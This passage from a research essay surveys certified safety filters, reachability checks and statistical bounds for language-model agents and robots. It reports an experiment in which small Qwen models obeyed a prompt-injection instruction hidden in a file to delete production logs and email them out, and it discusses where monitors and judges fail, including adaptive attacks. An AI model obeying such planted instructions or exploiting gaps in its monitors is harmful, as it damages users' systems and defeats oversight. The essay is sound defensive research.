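If the filter allowed everything, an agent could read the file, connect and send an email, for a bound of 100%. The filter therefore has to forbid email in this state. The most dangerous plan left is to read, connect and search three times, with a bound of

1 − (1 − 0.0248)³ ≈ 7.3%

This is still over the budget, so the filter forbids searching in this state too, and the bound falls to zero.

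| State | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neither private data nor network access | Everything | Nothing |
| Private data only | Everything | Nothing |
| Network access only | Everything | Nothing |
| Both | Read, connect, disconnect, halt | Search, email |

The agent can still do its job if it searches before it opens the private file. A filter that compared each search separately with the 5% budget would have allowed all three searches, since each has a bound of only 2.48%. A filter that took the logged rate of 1% as exact would also have allowed them. With 100,000 logged searches and the same leak rate, the bound would fall to 1.47% for one search and 4.3% for three, so all three would fit within the budget.

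Two searches would have a bound of 4.9%, but the filter can't allow two and forbid a third, because none of the facts in the state records how many searches the agent has made. The engineer could add one, but that would divide the logs among more states, leaving less data for each.

### Checking the certificate

Baheri and Wei compared a certificate with the true risk on a grid of 49 squares whose probabilities they had set. The agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one in at most 16 moves without entering a block of nine squares in the middle, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Given 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 10%, the method produced a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9%, so the certificate was valid but about eight times the true risk. They then built filters from 100 new datasets at each of two sizes, and the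 true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the budget.

Caution made the filter forbid 50.5% of the possible moves, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used the samples it discarded.

The other test used a simulated file system described by four facts, in which the agent had to get confirmation before changing a production file. The agent could do harm by changing permissions in production without confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a careful scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs and used each to screen the actions of a hostile controller.

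| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with hostile controller | Actions forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids any action seen fewer than 10 times in a state | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Logged frequencies taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

Two of the alternatives certified zero risk but failed every time, because their data contained no harmful sequences and they therefore forbade nothing. The robust filter forbade about four of the 96 combinations of state and action, and a competent agent still finished the task in 99% of runs. The filter's certified risk was practically zero, so it must have blocked almost every route to harm on the engineer's list of possible outcomes. The result probably depended mostly on that list and little on the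 estimated probabilities, which makes the grid a better test of the statistics.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also describes an agent by true-or-false facts and learns a Markov chain from logs, but its chain combines the agent with its environment. The chain therefore predicts what this particular agent is likely to do, and a new model would need a new chain. It works well as a warning system. In simulated driving, it predicted traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a setting with no false alarms. In household tasks, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% by prompting the agent to reconsider.

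### Three language models behind one filter

Baheri and Wei then put Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters behind the filter built from the scripted agent's logs. In 39 of 150 episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the episode. The table gives results for five of the seven controllers they tested.

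| Controller | Unsafe episodes, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% → 0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% → 0% | 3.3% → 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% → 0% | 55.3% → 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% → 0% | 59.3% → 59.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm. At temperature 0, the 7B model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes, and the filter stopped it by blocking only the deletions. The 3B model did better with the filter because it tended to change permissions too early, and after a refusal it went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

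These are small models from 2024, but the certificate doesn't depend on a model's ability. The same bound would hold for a far stronger model as long as it can act only through the listed calls and each call has only the listed outcomes. The risk is that a stronger model finds an unlisted effect of a call.

### What the logs cannot confirm

Of the methods applied to language models so far, this one offers the guarantee closest to the one for the car. Its calculation is exact, uses a state that people can inspect, and assumes a hostile controller. The method also gives the probability that the data were misleading. ReGuard's learned filter, by comparison, had no formal guarantee.

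The weakest point is the assumption that the facts capture everything relevant in the history. Baheri and Wei prove that if the history can shift the next-state probabilities by a total of η, the certified risk over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. For the ten calls in the file-system test, η must be at most 0.002 to keep this increase within one percentage point. The largest shift they measured was 0.08, which could be pure noise, since randomly shuffled data often gave values that high and sometimes reached 0.20. Their test can detect a badly chosen state. When they removed the fact about confirmation, four of seven testable combinations failed. But the test is far too coarse to show that the assumption holds as closely as a 5% budget requires, and they say that it can refute a set of facts but never certify one.

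The logs also have to describe the agent's current environment. If an administrator gives the "write" tool access to a new server, the old frequencies and list of outcomes no longer apply, and the certificate does not show this.

Facts also differ in how reliably a program can establish them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that handles email and payments. A program can check exactly whether today's transfers exceed a cap, or whether the user has withdrawn permission. But only a fallible classifier can judge whether an email contains personal information, because that depends on what the email means. As with Bajcsy and Fisac's inferred failure set, a certificate that relies on such a classifier doesn't count the leaks the classifier misses. Ray also proves that no filter of this kind can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" without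 interfering with proper behaviour, because nobody knows when the payment is made whether the confirmation will come.

### Language models that propose, reachability that checks

For physical machines, engineers can write down the state and often the dynamics. A language model can then propose actions while ordinary reachability analysis checks them. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this to automated driving. A program describes the traffic in words, and GPT-4o returns three manoeuvres in order of preference. For each manoeuvre, the program computes which positions the car could reach while carrying it out and avoiding the other vehicles. If this set becomes empty, the manoeuvre has no safe version and the program tries the next. If all three fail, the car follows a fail-safe plan, normally braking.

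In one case, the car was approaching a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and its user had asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane first, but this failed the safety check because the vehicle ahead would have taken up all the remaining space after 2.4 seconds. Moving right at constant speed also failed, but slowing down in the same lane passed. When Lin, Illing and Althoff added German traffic rules to the check, slowing down failed too, because the car could not keep the required distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe plan then brought the car to a stop.

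They compared SanDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver that learns from experience but has no such check. These are the results for the hardest of three settings, with 30 simulated runs of six seconds for each method:

| Method | Runs without a collision | Distance in completed runs | Time spent in fail-safe mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, others do the likeliest thing | 73.3% | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
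| SanDRA, others do anything physically plausible | 100% | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

The increase from 73.3% to 100% comes from treating the other drivers as a bounded disturbance instead of predicting them, which reduced progress by only about five metres. The traffic rules reduced progress much more, partly because most runs started with the car already too close to the one in front.

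A manoeuvre "verified" by SanDRA may still have no drivable path, because SanDRA computes a set somewhat larger than the positions the car can truly reach. If this larger set is empty, the manoeuvre is certainly impossible. The guarantee therefore rests on the fail-safe plan, which must always be ready and assumes that other drivers keep to the modelled limits.

SanDRA's timings also make it unclear what the language model contributes. GPT-4o needed 5.56 seconds per decision on average, too slow for driving in traffic, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres was faster than asking the model for its top three. The model can still be used to choose among safe manoeuvres to suit a preference, such as a passenger's wish for a cautious ride.

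SanDRA needs a model of the car. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 600 steps of recorded driving in an empty space. GPT-4o proposes speeds and turning rates for the next three to five steps. A program then uses the recordings to compute a *zonotope* for each step, a many-sided shape that contains every position the robot might reach, assuming bounded noise and a limit on how sharply the robot's dynamics can vary. If a shape overlaps an obstacle, the program adjusts the plan. If that fails, the robot follows its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

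Hafez and colleagues prove that a robot which starts safe stays safe, provided that obstacles stand still, sensors detect all of them instantly, and the bounds are correct. The bound on the dynamics has to come from recordings of the robot, so these must cover its behaviour well. The researchers report no collisions for a simulated TurtleBot3 or a real model car, but they don't say how many runs they made. With three obstacles and a three-step plan, the calculation took 0.04 seconds.

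A follow-up with two robots shows how much the reachability check depends on the description of the scene. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026), a walking robot with a camera guides a small car without one. A vision-language model marks obstacles and the floor where the robots may drive, and the reachability check withheld motion in 60.2% of 1,953 decisions. In one scene, the robots faced a descending staircase with no object in the way. A check for obstacles alone would have approved moving forward all 361 times, but the system refused every time because the stairs were not part of the marked floor. If the vision model had marked the stairs as floor, the reachability check would have approved moving forward despite the drop.

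### Checking a workflow before it runs

Many agents follow a workflow that a developer wrote in advance, and a program can search that workflow for dangerous paths before anyone uses the agent. The essay *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes such a check for refunds. The agent should not be able to pay out money until it has confirmed that the order exists, the goods have been returned and the amount is allowed. The program would consider every state the workflow permits, including some that may never occur, and report any path that reaches the payment step before confirming all three.

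*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler version. The program represents the workflow as a graph, removes every step at which a person gives approval, and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If it can, the workflow has a way around the approval. The check took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. It found that 55% of 18 workflows broke a rule requiring human approval, but the researchers wrote those workflows themselves, so the result demonstrates the tool and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

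Such a search needs no probabilities or logs, so it can rule out a path but can't show that a path is unlikely enough to accept. Its answer can be very reliable. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, used the proof checker Lean to prove that their search finds exactly the states an agent can reach within a given number of steps, in a finite model that the developer supplies. Their example of an agent that may send Alice a public summary of a private report shows how the model can fall short. If the policy requires only that the text be public, the monitor won't stop the agent from sending her any other public text instead.

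Barke and Murali describe a more serious case, in which the rules mention only reading and sending email. An agent that reads a message, leaks a password and then sends a reply breaks no rule. They suggest forbidding every kind of action that the rules don't explicitly allow, which would stop a leak through some other tool. It would not stop the agent from putting the password in the reply, because sending a reply is allowed. To catch that, the state would have to include a fact about what the text means, and the program would again have to rely on a fallible classifier.

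## Which guarantees survive when the state and the failure set are learned?

Baheri and Wei could certify their filter because an engineer had written down both the agent's state and the states that count as harm. When neural networks learn both from examples, two of the five premises behind the braking car's guarantee are in doubt: that the state determines the future, and that the failure set is correct. Proofs are still possible, but readers can easily overinterpret them because researchers use "safe" for three different claims.

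| Claim | What must also hold to reach the next claim |
|---|---|
| The latent vector stays in the learned region | The region contains no vector that a text judged harmful can produce |
| A classifier judges the text harmless | The classifier misses no harmful text, and the text alone determines whether anyone comes to harm |
| No harm occurs | – |

BarrierSteer, for example, proves a theorem about latent vectors and tests how a judge rates the text, but neither the theorem nor the tests cover what a reader does afterwards. In Bajcsy and Fisac's popcorn example, the kitchen could burn even if every message passed a classifier.

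### When a latent barrier protects the real system

Even the claim about latent vectors needs more than a good barrier function, because the latent model's predictions can be wrong. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out how wrong they may be. An encoder E compresses the full state x into a latent state, and the controller uses only the latent state. There are then two routes to the next latent state. One can run the real system f for a step and encode the result, or encode first and run the latent model f_z. The latent model is *approximately forward conjugate* to the real system, with error ε, if the two results never differ by more than ε:

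‖E(f(x)) − f_z(E(x))‖ ≤ ε for every state x in the region considered

Suppose h is a barrier function for the latent model, so that one step uses up at most a fraction α of its value. Suppose also that h changes by at most L times the distance between two latent points. The real system then satisfies

h(E(f(x))) ≥ (1 − α) h(E(x)) − Lε

The last term means that the real system may leave the set where h is zero or more, but it cannot go far. If h is at least −Lε/α now, then after the next step it is at least

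(1 − α)(−Lε/α) − Lε = −Lε/α

So the *enlarged* set, where h(E(x)) ≥ −Lε/α, is forward invariant.

This protects the system only if the enlarged set contains no unsafe state. Lutkus and colleagues therefore count a latent point as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it. The enlarged set must fit within these safe points, so a designer must leave a margin in advance.

In their example, two cars must stay at least β apart. The full state has six numbers (each car's position and heading), and the encoder reduces these to three (the relative position and the controlled car's heading). An unmodelled disturbance can add up to B to the controlled car's velocity, so the latent barrier must enforce a distance of at least β + B/α, which is 5 when β = 4.5, B = 1 and α = 2. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the cars together, they stayed more than 4.5 apart.

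Lutkus and colleagues wrote this encoder by hand, so they could derive ε. They estimated the error numerically for a learned encoder that compressed the state of a cart balancing a pole, which they say did not rigorously verify the result.

Both conditions are harder to meet for a language model. The error ε is a maximum over all texts, including those nobody has tried, so recordings can show that it is large but not that it is small. It may well be large when the latent state is a single hidden vector. Suppose two conversations have nearly the same vector, but after the same next token their vectors are a distance D apart because the earlier text differs. A latent model that makes one prediction for both must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. Searching for such pairs would be a quick way to test whether a representation could support a guarantee.

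### Checking a set instead of a point

*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended this result to systems whose exact state is unknown. Sensors are noisy, so the true state lies somewhere in a box around the estimate. A barrier function can be positive at the centre of the box and negative in a corner, and a filter that checks only the centre will miss this.

Their filter passes the whole box through the encoder, layer by layer, using zonotopes that are sure to contain every possible latent state. It then takes the lowest barrier value in the resulting shape. If the barrier is w·z + b and the shape has centre c and generating vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, the lowest value is

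w·c + b − Σⱼ |w·gⱼ|

The sum is the margin that the uncertainty requires, and it differs between barriers and from moment to moment.

In the test, a simulated drone had to carry a load on a 0.8-metre rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide. The encoder compressed 16 state variables into eight, and three barriers covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the swing of the load. The drone got through in all five scenarios when the filter checked sets, in one when it checked single points, and in two when it checked points with a fixed margin. The exact scores mean little because there were only five scenarios, and the point-based filter failed the easiest one but passed a harder one.

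The measured margins are a better reason to check sets. On average, vertical clearance needed a margin of 0.070 and swing needed 0.006, so the fixed margin of 0.031 was too small for vertical clearance and larger than necessary for swing. In 135 of 3,324 checks (4.1%), the centre of the box counted as safe but some other part of it did not. Wu and colleagues call these cases blind spots, although a low value somewhere in the box doesn't mean that the drone was there.

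However, the theorem does not cover the drone that Wu and colleagues flew. The latent model's worst observed error was 2.46. The filter kept a margin of 0.36 for vertical clearance, but an error that large could require about 2.69. They acknowledge that they have not certified that safety in the model transfers to the physical system. The safe flights are therefore experimental evidence rather than a proven guarantee, even though the drone has only 16 variables and known physics.

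Checking sets allows for measurement noise, which a chatbot doesn't have because the program has the exact text of the conversation. The uncertainty in a chatbot is about the reader and the next message, and nobody knows how large a box around a hidden vector would have to be to cover those.

### From "judged harmless" to "harmless"

Suppose a filter does keep every text on the side that a classifier accepts. Whether those texts are harmless depends on the classifier's errors, which Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build into the calculation. Let t be the share of harmful replies that a judge flags and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Then

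share flagged = f + (t − f) × share harmful

Suppose the judge flags 6% of replies. If it flags 90% of harmful replies (t) and 5% of harmless ones (f), about 1.2% of the replies are harmful. If t is 60% and f is 1%, about 8.5% are. The judge's verdicts are the same in both cases, so people have to label some of the replies to tell which case holds.

Feng and colleagues estimate t and f from a small set of human labels, then apply the judge to a much larger set and require an extra margin for the uncertainty in both estimates. Meeting that margin can take many human labels. Suppose a company wants to certify with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of replies are harmful, using the judge with t = 90% and f = 5%. By their formula, the company would need human labels on at least 1,750 harmless replies to give even a model that never did harm a 50% chance of passing. People who read 299 random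 replies and found no harm could certify the same 1% without a judge. Feng and colleagues also find that a judge has to be better to be worth using when failures are rare. Their opening illustration certifies a failure rate below 25%.

They warn that statistical validity "should not be conflated with objective moral correctness", because any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate. People also disagree about what is harmful, and someone who labels a recipe doesn't see what happens when it is used, such as which bowl a child takes.

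### A budget that no reply may overspend

Some researchers replace the worst-case guarantee with a limit on average safety cost. A separate model assigns a cost to every token, and the language model has to keep the average total per reply below a budget. *Physical AI* points out that this limit does not make individual runs safe. With a budget of 10, a model could give 99 replies with a cost of zero and one with a cost of 900, because the average would be 9.

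Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the budget to every reply. They add the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at the full budget d, and each token reduces it:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − costₜ) / γ

The discount factor γ makes later costs count slightly less, and dividing the remaining budget z by γ keeps it on the same scale as those costs. If z falls to zero or below, the reply receives an infinite penalty. The states where z ≤ 0 therefore form a failure set, with z as its margin function.

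Their theorem says that the best policy for this problem stays within the budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability one. The proof takes two sentences. If a policy had even a one-in-a-billion chance of overspending, the infinite penalty would make its expected cost infinite. So a policy with a finite expected cost has no chance of overspending. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. No token has a negative cost, since otherwise a reply could overspend and earn the money back.
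2. The latent state preserves all costs and all probabilities of what comes next. This is forward conjugacy with an error of zero.
3. A policy with a finite expected cost exists. Usually it does, because the model can refuse.
4. The program finds the best policy.

The assumption about the latent state is more plausible for Ji and colleagues' method than for methods that use a single vector, because theirs uses the whole key-value cache. The assumption that no cost is negative is doubtful, because their method's average cost was −1.01 on one model and −2.94 on the other.

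The program, InferenceGuard, also doesn't find the best policy. It samples many possible continuations, 32 tokens at a time, and a learned network helps it choose which to keep. On Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, the share of replies within the budget rose from 29.5% to 91.0%. On Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training, it rose from 75.9% to 100%. About one Alpaca reply in eleven still exceeded the budget, and each Alpaca reply took 71 seconds instead of 1.1.

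A much simpler program could keep to the budget every time by running the cost model on each finished reply and replacing any that went over the budget with a standard refusal, provided that the refusal itself was within the budget. InferenceGuard's contribution is to search for a *helpful* reply within the budget. In both cases, "safe" means only that the cost model gave the reply a low total. The same cost model guided InferenceGuard's search and scored the results. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

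In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) accept a small chance of error instead. After training, a model must pass a statistical test of whether its safety cost, which also comes from a learned model, stays within the limit.

### A thousand harmless replies

Statistics can bound the risk for a single prompt without any assumptions about the language model's internals. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) does this with Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals (1934). The model answers the same prompt many times, and only the choice of tokens is random.

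In the basic case, a judge finds nothing harmful in 1,000 independent replies. If the true probability of a harmful reply is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

So with 95% confidence, the probability is below about 0.3%. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives 0.37%. One harmful reply among the thousand would raise the 0.3% bound to about 0.47%.

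This bound holds only for that prompt, that judge and the same model settings. It doesn't cover a prompt that differs by even one word. It also offers less protection if people can try again. If the probability of a harmful reply is 0.3%, a user who sends the same prompt another thousand times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Sampling gives little information about very rare replies, so Nazeri and colleagues also search for them. All possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. The probabilities of the harmful replies found add up to a *lower* bound on p. To find them quickly, the program compares the hidden states of 64 harmful and 64 harmless examples and explores the branches that look most like the harmful ones. Because the hidden states only guide the search, a poor guide leads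 to fewer harmful replies found and a weaker bound, but the bound is still correct. This makes the result more robust than a certificate that relies on a learned region.

It also requires a harmful beginning to stay harmful whatever follows. Some judges don't meet this condition, since they may rate an insult as harmless once the next sentence condemns it. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of three forbidden terms, which does meet it. But a list can miss a harmful answer that uses other words, and it flags a harmless one that contains a listed term.

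In one test, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of a bomb, with a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1. The search gave a lower bound of about 0.4 in a million on the probability of a harmful reply, and sampling gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The true probability could be almost anywhere between them. The search can prove that a harmful reply is possible, but only the upper bound can support a claim of safety, and the search does not tighten it. Nazeri and colleagues leave bounds for whole distributions of prompts to future work.

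### A wrong judge, a change in use and an adversary

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify the judge itself. They adapt an existing safety classifier with a very small change, which in one version fits into 80 bits. This leaves little room for memorising the training examples, which limits how much worse the judge can be on new ones. On the BeaverTails dataset, their tightest upper bounds on the judge's error rate range from 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the model.

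These bounds are useful for a judge, but they guarantee much less about actual harm than about the judge's verdicts. Every harmful reply is either flagged by the judge or misjudged. Suppose a judge flags at most 0.3% of a stream of replies and is wrong about at most 16.9% of the same stream. Then up to 17.2% of the replies could be harmful, and 16.9 percentage points of that bound come from the judge's possible mistakes.

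A separate bound on missed attacks would be more informative. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes one from independent samples of malicious prompts, and another for false alarms from harmless ones. It also corrects for choosing the best of several candidate instructions for the judge. With 20 candidates and no misses in 1,000 attacks, this correction would raise the bound on missed attacks from 0.3% to about 0.6%. The bounds on misses and false alarms both depend on prompts being correctly labeled as malicious or harmless. If the labels are wrong, more data tightens the bounds without correcting the error.

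Certificates also stop applying when the conditions of use change. Lamb and colleagues require no change in the model that writes the replies, the way it chooses tokens, the system prompt or the distribution of users' prompts. A company that updates its model has to collect new labels and repeat the calculation.

An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption about prompts. The sample may include attacks, but only ones written before the test. An attacker who can try out the finished filter will look for prompts outside the sample. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped the prepared attacks but often failed to stop the adaptive one, so a bound based on the prepared attacks would have been correct for those but given no guarantee against the adaptive one. The multi-turn bounds of Liu and colleagues are similarly limited to attackers who change only a few characters.

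The best reply to these objections is that a conditional guarantee at least has explicit conditions. An ordinary attack success rate also depends on the model, the prompts and the judge, but readers easily forget this when they see a single percentage. When the conditions are explicit, a program can compare the model's files, settings and system prompt with the certified versions, and withdraw the certificate as soon as one of them changes. People can label fresh replies every month to check whether the judge has become less accurate. The prompts are harder to check, because users choose them and a monitor can detect a new kind of attack only after somebody has tried it.
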